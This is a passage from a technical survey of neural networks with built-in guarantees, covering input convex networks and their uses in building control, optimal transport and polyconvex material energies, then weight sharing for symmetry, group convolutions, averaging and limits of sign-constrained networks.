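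hₖ = σ(Wₖ(hₖ₋₁ ∘ [Aₖuₖ₋₁ + aₖ]₊) + Vₖ(x ∘ (Bₖuₖ₋₁ + dₖ)) + Cₖuₖ₋₁ + bₖ),

where ∘ multiplies vectors entry by entry and [ ]₊ replaces negative entries by zero.

For any fixed c, the values uₖ are constant, so hₖ₋₁ is multiplied by non-negative constants and x by constants of either sign. The formula therefore reduces to an ordinary ICNN in x. Only the matrices Wₖ need non-negative entries. As with partial monotonicity, the guarantee covers only inputs that have the same context.

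*Physics-informed linear regression is competitive with two Machine Learning methods* (2021), a paper on heating and cooling homes, describes a network that is convex in the control settings and room temperatures but not necessarily in sunlight or outdoor temperature, which the controller cannot change.

### One layer for each flat piece

Chen, Shi and Zhang (2018), in *Optimal Control Via Neural Networks*, prove that ICNNs with ReLU can approximate any convex function with bounded slopes on a bounded region. Such a function is close to the maximum of finitely many linear functions L₁, …, L_K, each with its own constant term. It remains to compute that maximum exactly, which they do by applying the formula for two numbers repeatedly:

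z₁ = ReLU(L₁ − L₂)

zᵢ = ReLU(zᵢ₋₁ + Lᵢ − Lᵢ₊₁) for i = 2, …, K − 1

f = z_{K−1} + L_K.

After step i, zᵢ is the amount by which the largest of L₁, …, Lᵢ exceeds Lᵢ₊₁, or zero if it doesn't. The differences between the linear functions can have coefficients of any sign, but they enter through direct connections from the input, and every weight on a hidden value is 1.

For example, the network computes max(−x, 0, 2x − 2) by setting z₁ = ReLU(−x) and z₂ = ReLU(z₁ + 2 − 2x), then outputting z₂ + 2x − 2. At x = −1, z₁ is 1, z₂ is 5 and the output is 1. At x = 3, z₁ and z₂ are both 0 and the output is 4, and both outputs match the maximum.

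The construction has K − 1 hidden layers of one neuron each, which quickly becomes impractical. Fifty tangent lines approximate x² between 0 and 1 to within 0.0001, and the construction needs 49 hidden layers to represent them. Using the same lines for each term of x₁² + x₂² gives 2,500 flat pieces and 2,499 hidden layers. But an ICNN with one hidden layer can compute the same function with 98 neurons, one for each of the 49 bends in each coordinate.

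A wide layer is efficient because different combinations of active neurons produce different flat pieces. Chen and colleagues state that K neurons in one hidden layer can produce 2ᴷ pieces. In *Universal neural network approximation of symmetric polyconvex energies and envelopes*, Gammer (2026) points out that this count is too high when neurons outnumber inputs, because not every combination can occur. With two inputs, 98 neurons can produce at most 4,852 pieces. Some functions still need a deep ICNN. Bakaev and colleagues prove that an ICNN needs exactly n − 1 hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers.

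### Minimising over the input

A convex function has no false local minima. Suppose f(y) is lower than f(x). For every t between 0 and 1,

f(x + t(y − x)) ≤ (1 − t)·f(x) + t·f(y) < f(x).

Taking t close to zero gives points arbitrarily close to x with a lower value, so x isn't a local minimum. Any local minimum is therefore a global one. Several inputs may share the lowest value, since a ReLU network can be flat around its minimum. *Optimizing Functionals on the Space of Probabilities with Input Convex Neural Networks* (2021) mentions the option of adding a small multiple of the squared length of x, which makes the minimiser unique.

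For ReLU networks, the search is a linear program, meaning an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The program replaces each equation z = max(0, a) with the two constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a. Raising z cannot lower the output, because the weights on hidden values are non-negative, so the program and the network have the same minimum. Amos, Xu and Kolter consider solving the linear program impractical for their tasks and use approximate gradient-based methods instead.

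Chen and colleagues applied the idea to model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and plans again. This requires more sign constraints, because each predicted state becomes an input to the next prediction. That state is a convex function of the earlier control settings, so the composition rule requires the network to be non-decreasing in it. *Real-Time Machine-Learning-Based Optimization Using Input Convex Long Short-Term Memory Network* (2023) states that convexity over several steps is guaranteed if the weights on the inputs are non-negative as well.

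Chen and colleagues supply −u as an additional input so that the output can still fall as a control setting u rises. A positive weight on −u acts as a negative weight on u. They can't do the same for predicted states, because the negative of a convex function is generally not convex. Their model therefore cannot represent a system in which a higher state now leads to a lower state later.

They tested the method on a simulated 12-storey office building with 16 adjustable settings. The controller planned six hours ahead and had to keep temperatures between 19 and 24°C. They compared an input-convex recurrent network, which applies the same layers at every time step, with an ordinary recurrent network and a linear heat-transfer model.

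| Model | Prediction error | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear heat-transfer model | 0.240 | 4.07% |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 0.051 | 11.73% |
| Input-convex recurrent network | 0.054 | 23.25% |

The ordinary network predicted energy use slightly better, but optimising over it produced erratic settings and much smaller savings. This fits the theory, although the result comes from a single simulated building. The guarantee also concerns the model's minimum, which is the building's minimum only if the model is accurate.

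*Input Convex Neural Networks for Building MPC* (2020) reports two five-day cooling experiments in a real Swiss apartment, in which the controller kept the rooms within the comfort limits while minimising energy use. Cooling suits the method because an upper limit on a convex prediction leaves a convex set of allowed settings, whereas a lower limit generally doesn't. *Physics-informed linear regression is competitive with two Machine Learning methods*, a later paper by the same group, includes ICNNs as one of the two methods. A convex network is therefore not always worth the trouble when a linear model, which is also convex, fits well enough.

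Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time, which can be too slow for a controller that evaluates them repeatedly (*Scalable Distributed Learning-Based MPC for Heterogeneous Consumer-Prosumer Building Aggregations*, 2026). *Input Convex Encoder-Only Transformer for Computationally Efficient Model Predictive Control* (2026) instead builds an input-convex transformer, again adding negative copies of only the control settings.

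### The gradient as an optimal transport map

The gradient of an ICNN (the vector of its slopes in each input) is useful in optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution of points onto another at the lowest total cost. By Brenier's theorem, which Gagneux and colleagues recount, the lowest-cost map is the gradient of a convex function if the cost is the squared distance and the starting distribution is spread out smoothly enough.

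In one dimension, the slope of a convex function never falls, so the map keeps the points in order. Moving 0 to 2 and 1 to 3 costs 4 + 4 = 8, whereas the crossed assignment costs 9 + 1 = 10. In any dimension, the gradient T of a convex function satisfies

(T(x) − T(y))·(x − y) ≥ 0.

Expanding the squares shows that this condition holds exactly when swapping the destinations of x and y wouldn't reduce the cost. Training an ICNN therefore only has to make the moved points match the target distribution.

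In *Learning single-cell perturbation responses using neural optimal transport*, Bunne, Stark and colleagues (2023) used this to predict how cells respond to drugs. Measuring a cell usually destroys it, so the data consist of one set of untreated cells and a different set of treated ones. Their method, CellOT, trains a pair of ICNNs for each drug and uses the gradient of one to predict the treated state of each untreated cell.

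They exposed a mixture of two melanoma cell lines to 34 treatments for eight hours and measured proteins in individual cells. They also used a gene-expression dataset with nine treatments. CellOT matched the distribution of treated cells better than methods based on autoencoders, which learn a compressed description of each cell and shift it to represent the drug's effect. Its errors were typically about a tenth as large. The autoencoders tended to capture the average response but miss differences between groups of cells.

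Convexity guarantees that the map reaches its output distribution by moving points the smallest average squared distance, but not that cells respond to drugs this way. Bunne and colleagues assume they do because they expect drugs to change cells gradually. Without paired measurements, they can test the predicted populations but not whether each cell is matched to the right outcome.

### Energies that are polyconvex and symmetric

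Models of elastic materials combine convexity with symmetry. The deformation gradient F is a 3 × 3 matrix that describes how a small piece of material stretches and rotates. The function W(F) gives the energy stored in the piece, and its derivative gives the stress. Rotating the deformed piece must not change its energy, so W(QF) = W(F) for every rotation Q, a condition called objectivity. The energy must also approach infinity as the volume shrinks to zero.

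These two requirements mean that the energy cannot be convex in F. Let I be the undeformed state and R = diag(−1, −1, 1) a half-turn. By objectivity both have the same energy, so convexity would keep the energy at or below that value everywhere on the line segment between them. But their midpoint, diag(0, 0, 1), compresses the material to zero volume, and the energy must grow without limit near it.

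In the 1970s John Ball proposed a weaker condition. An energy is *polyconvex* if

W(F) = P(F, cof F, det F)

for some convex function P. The cofactor matrix cof F describes how areas change, and the determinant det F how volume changes. In the example, I and R both have determinant 1, so the midpoint of the two triples also has 1 as its last entry. The squashed state has determinant 0, so it is a different point and P can be infinite there.

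Klein, Kalina and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advances in polyconvex anisotropic hyperelasticity* that polyconvexity implies ellipticity, a stability condition that makes simulations of the material well behaved. An ICNN that takes F, cof F and det F as inputs is polyconvex by construction, but not necessarily objective. The polyconvex network in *A Neural-Network Framework to Learn History-Dependent Constitutive Laws* (2026) has this problem.

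Objectivity is easy to guarantee with inputs that rotations leave unchanged, such as the entries of C = FᵀF. The difficulty is that some of these entries aren't convex in F. The entry C₁₁ is a sum of squares, F₁₁² + F₂₁² + F₃₁², so it is convex, but C₁₂ contains products such as F₁₁F₁₂ and is not even polyconvex. Klein and colleagues replace C₁₂ by

(C₁₁ + C₂₂ + 2C₁₂)/2,

which is the squared length, after deformation, of a unit line drawn diagonally between the first two axes. It is convex in F, and together with C₁₁ and C₂₂ it determines C₁₂.

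C is determined by six such squared lengths. Klein and colleagues add six corresponding quantities for areas, as well as det F and −det F, giving 14 inputs. The squared quantities are convex but not linear in F and cof F, so the network that takes them as inputs must be non-decreasing as well as convex. The inputs include both signs of the determinant because it is itself an argument of P, so the energy may rise or fall with it. *Polyconvex neural-network surrogates with learned paired directional features for anisotropic hyperelastic homogenization* (2026) also builds its inputs from stretched lengths, but it learns the directions from data and works in two dimensions.

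A crystal or a manufactured lattice may have further symmetries, so that rotating the material before deforming it makes no difference. If the symmetry group G is finite, Klein and colleagues average the energy over it:

W_sym(F) = (1/|G|) Σ W(FQᵀ), summed over all Q in G.

Applying a member of G to the input only reorders the terms being averaged, so the average is invariant. The average is also polyconvex, because it is a non-negative sum of polyconvex functions, and objective, because every term is. Averaging likewise makes any convex function of two numbers symmetric, as (f(x₁, x₂) + f(x₂, x₁))/2. For a cubic material, G contains 24 rotations, so each evaluation takes 24 passes through the network. If G is infinite, averaging over a finite subset gives only approximate symmetry.

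A model can also combine guarantees with soft constraints. *Compression of Polyconvex Envelopes of Isotropic Functions* (Neumeier and Salmon, 2026) builds convexity and monotonicity into the weights but encourages symmetry only through the training loss.

Polyconvexity can be too strict. In *On limitations of polyconvexity*, Klein, Ortigosa and colleagues (2026) prove that two energies are elliptic but not polyconvex, so requiring polyconvexity excludes some stable materials. They also report that polyconvex networks fit some microstructured materials poorly. In such cases they suggest a different polyconvex design, a relaxed convexity condition or, given enough varied data, an unconstrained model.

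### A universality theorem for small deformations

In October 2026, Gammer proved that a type of convex network can approximate every *symmetric polyconvex* energy. "Symmetric" refers to the input matrix, not to an invariance. For small deformations, the energy depends only on the strain ε, the symmetric part of the matrix of displacement slopes. In three dimensions, an energy is symmetric polyconvex exactly when it has the form G(ε, cof ε), where G is convex and never increases when a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues is added to its second argument.

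An obvious design is a ReLU ICNN with sign constraints on the weights that multiply cof ε. Gammer shows that this design fails for the same reason that non-negative ReLU networks can't compute a maximum. One of the energies in question contains

m(u, v) = max(−2u − v, −u − 2v),

where u and v are diagonal entries of cof ε. Both linear functions decrease in u and v, as required, but computing their maximum with ReLU uses their difference, −u + v, which increases in v. Any ReLU network that obeys the constraints satisfies

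f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) ≥ f(1, 0) + f(0, 1).

For m, the left side is −3 and the right side is −2. To close this gap of 1, the network must be wrong by at least 1/4 at one of the four points.

Gammer replaces ReLU with an activation that outputs the larger of two neurons' totals. This compares the two linear functions directly, so no subtraction is necessary. The theorem applies to every symmetric polyconvex energy on 3 × 3 strain matrices that is finite for every strain, which excludes energies that become infinite at zero volume. For any such energy, any closed bounded set of strains and any tolerance, some network of this kind approximates the energy to within that tolerance on the whole set. The energy need not be isotropic, so the material may respond differently in different directions.

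The energy of an isotropic material depends only on the three eigenvalues of ε, not on their order. Averaging the network over their six orderings guarantees this symmetry, and Gammer notes that it preserves the approximation result. But the theorem does not bound the network's size, and its proof again adds one layer for each flat piece.

In a two-dimensional test, Gammer trained a small network to find the largest symmetric polyconvex function below a given energy. Along the line Gammer examined, the result was within 5% of the known answer, except close to the origin. The architecture guaranteed symmetric polyconvexity, but training used only a penalty to keep the function below the energy, and the function exceeded the energy by up to 1% on part of the line.

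## Proofs that shared weights give equivariance

A sign rule restricts each weight separately. A symmetry instead requires certain weights to be equal, and a short calculation shows which ones.

### Groups and their actions

A *group* is a collection of transformations that includes doing nothing, the inverse of every member, and the result of applying any two members in a row. The six ways of reordering three items form a group, and so do the three cyclic shifts, which move every item along by zero, one or two places and wrap items from the end back to the start. Both are finite, whereas the rotations of a plane through every angle about a fixed point form an infinite group.

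An *action* of a group specifies what each member does to a list of numbers. If a member g reorders the list, its action is multiplication by a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Turning a square image by 90° also permutes its pixels. Turning an arrow in the plane by 45° mixes its coordinates, taking (1, 0) to roughly (0.71, 0.71), so it is not a permutation.

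The same group can act differently on a layer's inputs and outputs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe a layer that reads a 4 × 5 image and has five outputs. Shifting the image shifts the outputs, but flipping it leaves them unchanged.

### Which weights must be equal

Let the matrices A_g and B_g describe how g acts on a layer's inputs and outputs, and leave the bias and activation aside for now. The layer is equivariant if transforming the input and then multiplying by W gives the same result as multiplying by W and then transforming:

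W A_g x = B_g W x for every input x and every g in the group.

Because this holds for every x, the matrices themselves must be equal, so W A_g = B_g W.

If the actions are permutations, this equation says exactly which weights to tie. Let W(m, n) be the weight from input n to output m, and let g(n) be the position to which g moves entry n. After the transformation, position g(n) contains xₙ, so output g(m) is

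Σₙ W(g(m), g(n)) xₙ.

Equivariance requires this to equal the original output m, which was Σₙ W(m, n) xₙ. Two such sums agree for every x only if their coefficients agree, so

W(g(m), g(n)) = W(m, n).

Ravanbakhsh (2020), in *Universal Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons*, derives the same rule with matrices. The pairs (m, n) that the group can move onto one another form an *orbit*. W satisfies the equation exactly when it has the same value throughout each orbit, so the layer has one free weight per orbit.

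Training cannot break the pattern if the program stores one weight for each orbit and uses it in every position of that orbit. The gradient for that weight is the sum of the gradients for all its positions. Unlike a sign constraint, weight sharing needs no clipping or squaring.

### Two cases on three inputs

An unconstrained layer with three inputs and three outputs has nine weights. Suppose that reordering the inputs in any way should reorder the outputs in the same way. A permutation can move the pair (1, 1) to (2, 2) or (3, 3), but not to (1, 2), because it never sends one position to two places. It can move (1, 2) to any other pair of different positions. There are thus two orbits, the three diagonal entries and the six others. With I for the identity matrix and J for the matrix of ones, the layer is

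W = aI + b(J − I),

whose rows are (a, b, b), (b, a, b) and (b, b, a). Each output is a times its own input plus b times the sum of the other inputs. With a = 2 and b = 1, the input (1, 2, 4) gives (8, 9, 11), and swapping the first two inputs gives (9, 8, 11). The hand-made network in the opening section used the same two weights on two inputs.

Now suppose that W must be equivariant only to cyclic shifts. A shift preserves the number of steps from m to n, counted around the circle, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The pairs (m, n) therefore form three orbits, and the rows of W are (a, b, c), (c, a, b) and (b, c, a). Each output is a weighted sum of the input at its own position and the next two inputs around the circle, always with weights a, b and c in that order. This operation is a *convolution* with filter (a, b, c), and most image networks rely on convolutions.

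With the filter (1, −1, 0), the input (1, 2, 4) gives (−1, −2, 3). Shifting the input to (4, 1, 2) gives (3, −1, −2), which is the original output shifted the same way. Swapping the first two entries of the original input gives (1, −3, 2), which is not a reordering of the original output. A smaller group thus leaves more weights free, so the layer can compute more functions.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues apply the method to less familiar symmetries. In one example, the inputs form two sets of three, and neither the order within a set nor the order of the sets matters. One weight connects each input to its own output, another connects it to the other outputs in its set, and a third connects it to the outputs in the other set. Another example has eight pixels in two rings of four, and a 90° turn moves each pixel to the next place in its ring. Only a full turn returns a pixel to its place, so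 every orbit contains four input-output pairs.

| Symmetry | Weights without tying | Weights with tying |
|---|---|---|
| All reorderings of 3 inputs | 9 | 2 |
| Cyclic shifts of 3 inputs | 9 | 3 |
| Reorderings within and between 2 sets of 3 | 36 | 3 |
| 90° turns of 8 pixels | 64 | 16 |

The saving grows with the number of inputs. For all reorderings of 100 inputs, the layer has two weights instead of 10,000.

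For shifts of an image, weight sharing alone gives a filter as large as the image. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that this is inefficient and generalises less well than a small filter. Convolutional networks therefore set most filter weights to zero, which preserves equivariance because the same weights are zero at every position. *HexaConv* (2018) notes that convolution is exactly equivariant to shifts only on an infinite plane. On a finite image, a shift can push part of the picture over the edge. Treating opposite edges as neighbours makes equivariance exact, but only for shifts that wrap around.

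### Biases, channels and the output layer

The bias must satisfy B_g b = b, so outputs that the group can move to one another's positions need the same bias. In both three-input cases, all three outputs therefore share one bias.

A layer with only two or three weights can represent a narrow range of functions, so practical layers have several *channels*. Each channel is a complete set of neurons on which the group acts, and each pair of input and output channels has its own tied matrix. A layer with 16 input channels, 32 output channels and full permutation symmetry has 16 × 32 × 2 = 1,024 weights, however many items each channel contains.

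To make the whole network invariant, the output layer must give equal weights to values that the group can exchange. If the group can move any value to any position, each output can use only the sum over each channel. Such a layer applied directly to the input could not distinguish (1, 2, 4) from (0, 0, 7), because both add up to 7. An equivariant hidden layer that applies max(0, x − 3) to each entry before the sum can distinguish them, giving 1 for the first list and 4 for the second.

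This design applies the same function φ to each item, adds the results and applies a second function ρ to the sum. Sagel, Sahu and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge as Invariance*, recount a theorem that every permutation-invariant function of a set has the form ρ(Σφ(x)) if the items come from a countable collection. The theorem allows any functions φ and ρ, including ones that would be hard for a network to learn.

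### The activation must respect the symmetry too

Let H_g describe how g acts on the hidden layer. For a network with one hidden layer and no biases, the full argument is

W₂σ(W₁A_g x) = W₂σ(H_g W₁x) = W₂H_g σ(W₁x) = B_g W₂σ(W₁x).

The first and last steps use the equation for a single layer. The middle step requires σ(H_g h) = H_g σ(h), which means the group can act before or after the activation with the same result. This holds if H_g is a permutation and σ applies the same scalar function to every entry.

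For most other matrices, applying ReLU before the matrix can give a different result from applying it after. Rotating the vector (0, 1) by 90° anticlockwise gives (−1, 0), which ReLU changes to (0, 0). Applying ReLU first leaves (0, 1) unchanged, and the rotation then gives (−1, 0).

*Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof of which matrices H_g commute with ReLU. Suppose one row of H_g has two non-zero entries, p and q, with p ≤ q, and the hidden vector has 1 in p's column, −1 in q's column and zeros elsewhere. Applying ReLU first removes the −1, so multiplying by the row gives p. Multiplying first gives p − q, which is at most zero, so ReLU returns 0. The two results agree only if p = 0, which contradicts the assumption, so each row has at most one non-zero entry. Because H_g is invertible, every row and column must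 have exactly one. That entry must be positive because ReLU sets negative values to zero. In a ReLU hidden layer, H_g can therefore only be a permutation combined with positive rescaling.

Other common activations are hardly more flexible. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) considers a slightly broader condition, in which a matrix applied before the activation can become a different matrix after it. Even then, leaky ReLU allows only permutations with positive rescaling. A bell-shaped activation has the same value at z and −z, so it allows permutations with changes of sign, but no other rescaling. *Relative Representations* (2024) notes that sigmoid and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, allow at most a permutation combined with a rescaling.

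### What continuous rotations need instead

This restriction rules out ordinary ReLU layers for continuous rotations. As the angle increases smoothly from zero, H_g must also change smoothly, so it can't jump from one permutation to another, and only its positive scaling factors can change. Two half-turns make a full turn, which changes nothing, so the factor for a half-turn must square to 1 and, being positive, must equal 1. The same reasoning applies to a third or a hundredth of a turn, so the hidden values cannot change at any angle.

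If the input is an arrow in the plane, a half-turn changes x to −x, so W₁x must equal −W₁x. W₁x is therefore zero, and the layer's output does not depend on its input.

One option is to require equivariance only for a finite group of rotations. *Learning Equivariant Representations* (2020) describes networks for three-dimensional data that use the 24 rotational symmetries of a cube or the 60 of an icosahedron. The hidden layer has a value for each rotation, and applying a rotation from the group only permutes these values. Applying ReLU to each value therefore preserves equivariance, but the guarantee doesn't cover rotations outside the group.

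Another is to make the hidden features rotate. A network can group its hidden values into vectors and use an activation that multiplies each vector h by a number s(|h|), which depends only on its length. A rotation R doesn't change the length, so

s(|Rh|) Rh = R(s(|h|) h).

The equation W A_g = B_g W still determines the allowed weights, but here it sets some to zero as well as tying others together. Suppose a layer maps one three-dimensional vector to another and must be equivariant to rotations. W must commute with half-turns about the three axes, so its off-diagonal entries are zero. It must also commute with the rotation that sends each axis to the next, so its diagonal entries are equal. This leaves W = aI, which has one weight instead of nine. The bias must be zero because only the zero vector stays the same under every rotation.

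Vectors record directions but not more detailed shapes, which many networks represent with *spherical harmonics*, a standard family of functions on the sphere. They come in degrees ℓ = 0, 1, 2, ..., with 2ℓ + 1 functions in each degree, and a rotation mixes only functions of the same degree. A degree-0 feature is a single number that rotations leave unchanged, and a degree-1 feature is equivalent to a vector. A degree-2 feature has five numbers and can describe, for example, how much a shape is stretched along some axis. As with vectors, a linear layer can only multiply a whole feature by one number and add features of the same degree. The activation must also treat each feature as a unit, for instance by scaling all its entries by the same rotation-invariant number.

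### Attention without position information

Attention is the central operation of the transformer, the architecture of most large language models. It works on a list of vectors, one for each *token* (a word or part of a word). Three matrices, the same for every token, turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. As Sagel and colleagues write it, the output for token i is

aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where vⱼ is the value of token j and the weight αᵢⱼ depends on how similar query i is to key j.

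Suppose we reorder the tokens. The queries, keys and values move with them, because every token uses the same matrices. The similarity between any two tokens stays the same, so the attention weight between them doesn't change. The sum for each token contains the same terms as before in a different order, so the token has the same output at its new position. Attention is therefore permutation-equivariant. The rest of a transformer layer applies the same function to each token separately, so a stack of layers is also equivariant.

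The permutation-equivariant layer aI + b(J − I) computes each item's output by giving all the other items the same fixed weight b. Attention is also permutation-equivariant but much more flexible, because it computes a separate weight for each pair of items from their content.

Language depends on word order, so language models break the symmetry by design. They add information about each token's position, and many also let a token attend only to earlier ones. Order-invariant language models have to undo both effects wherever order should not matter.

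### From perceptrons to group convolutions

The idea of tying weights to get symmetry is almost as old as neural networks. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, studied perceptrons, which add up weighted yes-or-no features of a picture and output yes if the total exceeds a threshold. They introduced their method with the problem of deciding whether two pixels, each 0 or 1, are equal.

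Suppose αx₁ + βx₂ > θ holds exactly when the two pixels are equal. Swapping the pixels doesn't change whether they are equal, so βx₁ + αx₂ > θ holds in the same cases. Averaging the two inequalities gives a perceptron with the same answers whose weights both equal γ = (α + β)/2. Its weighted sum is γ times the number of pixels that are 1. This sum must exceed θ when that number is 0 or 2, but not when it is 1, which is impossible because the sum at 1 is the average of the sums at 0 and 2.

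Their *group invariance theorem* generalises this argument. If a perceptron computes a function that is invariant under a finite group, and the group maps every available feature to an available feature, then some perceptron computes the same function with equal weights on all features that the group can exchange. Minsky and Papert used the theorem to prove limits on what perceptrons can compute. For example, if a perceptron's features are single pixels and its answer is invariant under a group that can move any pixel to any position, it can only test whether the number of black pixels is above or below some threshold. The theorem became a central tool of their book, *Perceptrons* (1969).

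Shawe-Taylor (1989), in *Building symmetries into feedforward networks*, extended the theorem to networks with several layers and used it to design them. A *symmetry network* has a group of rearrangements of its neurons that preserve every weight and leave the output neurons in place, so applying one of these rearrangements to the inputs cannot change the output. A later Shawe-Taylor paper, *Threshold Network Learning in the Presence of Equivalences*, proved that the number of examples sufficient for reliable learning depends on the number of different weights, not the number of connections. *Symmetries and Discriminability in Feedforward Network Architectures* (1993) applied the design to graphs, so that renumbering a graph's nodes doesn't change the output.

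According to Ravanbakhsh, the field overlooked this early work when interest in neural networks revived. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, took convolution as their starting point. An ordinary convolution compares an image with shifted copies of a filter. It is not equivariant to rotations, because turning the image without turning the filter gives different comparisons. Cohen and Welling also compare the image with rotated and reflected copies. For an image f and a filter ψ, with one channel, their first layer computes

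(f ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y),

where the sum runs over pixel positions y and g combines a shift with a rotation or reflection. *Representation Theory of UT₃(F₃) and its Applications to Equivariant Decomposition* (2025) sets out this formula and the version for later layers, whose filters are functions on the group instead of the image.

The proof is a change of variable. Transforming the image by u replaces f(y) with f(u⁻¹y). Substituting y = uz gives

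Σ_y f(u⁻¹y) ψ(g⁻¹y) = Σ_z f(z) ψ((u⁻¹g)⁻¹z) = (f ⋆ ψ)(u⁻¹g).

Transforming the input moves the layer's output values to different places without changing them. With four rotations, each filter produces four feature maps, and turning the image by 90° turns each map and moves it to the next of the four slots. Because this only permutes the values, applying ReLU to each one preserves equivariance. Cohen and Welling report that handling shifts, reflections and 90° rotations adds almost no computational overhead.

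### What parameter sharing can and cannot enforce

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues proved in 2017 that a layer is equivariant to exactly the permutations that preserve its tying pattern, if untied weights have different values. Their proof assumes a strictly monotone activation, which excludes ReLU. But the function max(0, w·x) determines the weights w, so the conclusion also holds for a ReLU layer without biases.

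Designing a layer for a chosen group therefore means finding a weight-sharing pattern with the right symmetries. Tying the weights of all pairs in each orbit always gives equivariance to the group, but sometimes to a larger group as well. For example, the 12 even permutations of four items, which are those that an even number of swaps can produce, can move any pair of different positions to any other such pair. The orbits are the same as for all 24 permutations, so the layer is again aI + b(J − I). Any layer with four inputs and four outputs that is equivariant to the even permutations is therefore equivariant to the odd ones too.

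Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give a second recipe that omits many of the connections. The resulting layer is equivariant to the chosen group and no larger one, provided that every group element except the identity moves every input and every output. Group convolution is a special case. Sagel and colleagues mention a later result that, for certain group actions, convolution is necessary for equivariance as well as sufficient.

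All these methods assume that the designer knows the symmetry. *Equivariance Discovery by Learned Parameter-Sharing* (Yeh, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that instead learns which weights to tie by testing candidate patterns on held-out data. In experiments, the method recovered known permutation and shift symmetries. The guarantee covers the pattern the method selects, which may not be the true symmetry.

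### Averaging over the group

A network can also be equivariant without any constraint on its weights or activations. Take any function f, apply it to every transformed copy of the input, reverse the transformation on each output and average the results:

f_sym(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g B_g⁻¹ f(A_g x),

where |G| is the number of members of the group. The symmetric energy in the previous section, which averages over the 24 rotations of a cube, is an invariant example. Transforming the input by h replaces A_g with A_gh. As g runs through the group, so does k = gh, and B_g⁻¹ = B_h B_k⁻¹. The sum therefore contains the same terms as before, each multiplied by B_h, so f_sym(A_h x) = B_h f_sym(x).

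Averaging can improve accuracy. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem by Elesedy and Zaidi showing that averaging never increases the expected squared error when the target function is invariant and the group doesn't change the distribution of the data.

Averaging over a group G requires |G| evaluations per prediction, which is prohibitive when G contains all 3,628,800 orderings of ten items. Averaging over a random sample of G takes less computation but loses the guarantee. Yeh and colleagues note that the result is invariant only to the transformations in the sample, and only if the sample is itself a group.

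Averaging a network with one hidden layer over the group G produces a network with tied weights. Averaging replaces each hidden neuron with |G| neurons whose input weights are transformed copies of the original ones. The weights are tied because the group permutes these neurons.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect on size with the function

max(|a|, |b|, |a − b|) = σ(a) + σ(−b) + σ(b − a),

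where σ is ReLU. Swapping a and b or changing both signs leaves the function unchanged, but these transformations don't simply permute the three neurons. Averaging over the four members of the group gives 12 neurons, of which only six are different: those for a, −a, b, −b, a − b and b − a. Chen and colleagues prove that no smaller network with layerwise equivariance can compute this function. However, tying leaves the six-neuron network with only five free parameters, compared with nine in an unconstrained network with three neurons. They also prove that, for invariant functions and one hidden layer, layerwise equivariance never requires more than about twice as many neurons.

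### Universality with large hidden layers

Ravanbakhsh uses averaging to prove that equivariant networks with one hidden layer can approximate every continuous equivariant function on a bounded region. The theorem covers any finite group that permutes the inputs and outputs. The group must act *regularly* on each hidden channel, which means that for any two neurons in the channel, exactly one group member moves the first to the second. Each channel therefore has as many neurons as the group has members, and the number of channels can grow as needed.

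The proof starts with an unconstrained network that approximates the target to within ε on the region and on all its transformed copies. In the invariant case, it then averages the network's outputs over the transformed inputs A_g x. The target has the same value at all of these inputs, so each output is within ε of that value, and so is the average. The averaged network has tied weights and |G| hidden neurons for every original one, which is the architecture in the theorem. The equivariant case works the same way, with the inverse transformations applied to the outputs before averaging.

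The even permutations of four inputs show why the size of the hidden layer matters. The product of the differences xᵢ − xⱼ over all six pairs with i < j stays the same under an even permutation but changes sign under an odd one. If each hidden channel has only four neurons, which are permuted in the same way as the inputs, every tied matrix has one value on its diagonal and one value everywhere else. An invariant network built from such matrices also gives the same output after an odd permutation, so it cannot approximate the product at any depth or with any number of channels. With 12 neurons per channel, a single hidden layer is enough to approximate it.

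For cyclic shifts of n inputs, a regular channel has n neurons. Ravanbakhsh therefore shows that ordinary convolutional networks with one hidden layer are universal if the filters are as large as the input and the edges wrap around. For all permutations of n items, a regular channel has n! neurons, or 3,628,800 for ten items.

Some networks for sets and graphs use *high-order* layers instead, with a neuron for every list of D positions. Ravanbakhsh proves that D = n is enough for universality under all permutations of n items, which improves on an earlier bound of n(n − 1)/2 for invariant functions. For ten items, this reduces D from 45 to 10, but a channel still has 10¹⁰ neurons. Practical permutation-equivariant networks use far smaller hidden layers, so this theorem does not guarantee their universality.

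## Theorems on what sign-constrained networks cannot do cheaply

As the opening section explained, every ReLU network with non-negative weights approximates √x on [0, 1] with a maximum error of at least 1/8. The straight line x + 1/8 achieves this error, because √x − x lies between 0 and 1/4 on this interval, so adding hidden neurons can't reduce the maximum error further.

Threshold activations remove this obstacle, but the network then needs more than one hidden layer. Mikulincer and Reichman illustrate why one is not enough with the points (2, 0) and (0, 2), labeled 0, and (1, 1), labeled 1. None of the points lies below another in both coordinates, so the labels are consistent with a monotone function.

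Suppose a neuron with non-negative weights w₁ and w₂ is on at (1, 1), meaning that w₁ + w₂ reaches its switching level. The larger of 2w₁ and 2w₂ is at least w₁ + w₂, so the neuron is also on at (2, 0) or (0, 2). If the output bias is zero, the outputs at those two points must therefore add up to at least the output at (1, 1), so they can't both be 0 when the output at (1, 1) is 1.

Mikulincer and Reichman treat an output bias as a routine extension, but it matters for these three points. Let [x₁ ≥ 1] stand for a neuron that outputs 1 when x₁ is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. The network [x₁ ≥ 1] + [x₂ ≥ 1] − 1 then fits all three labels. Adding the point (0, 0) with label 0 makes a fit impossible for every bias. A neuron that is on at (0, 0) is on at all four points, so it acts like part of the bias, and the same reasoning about the other neurons gives

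N(2, 0) + N(0, 2) ≥ N(1, 1) + N(0, 0).

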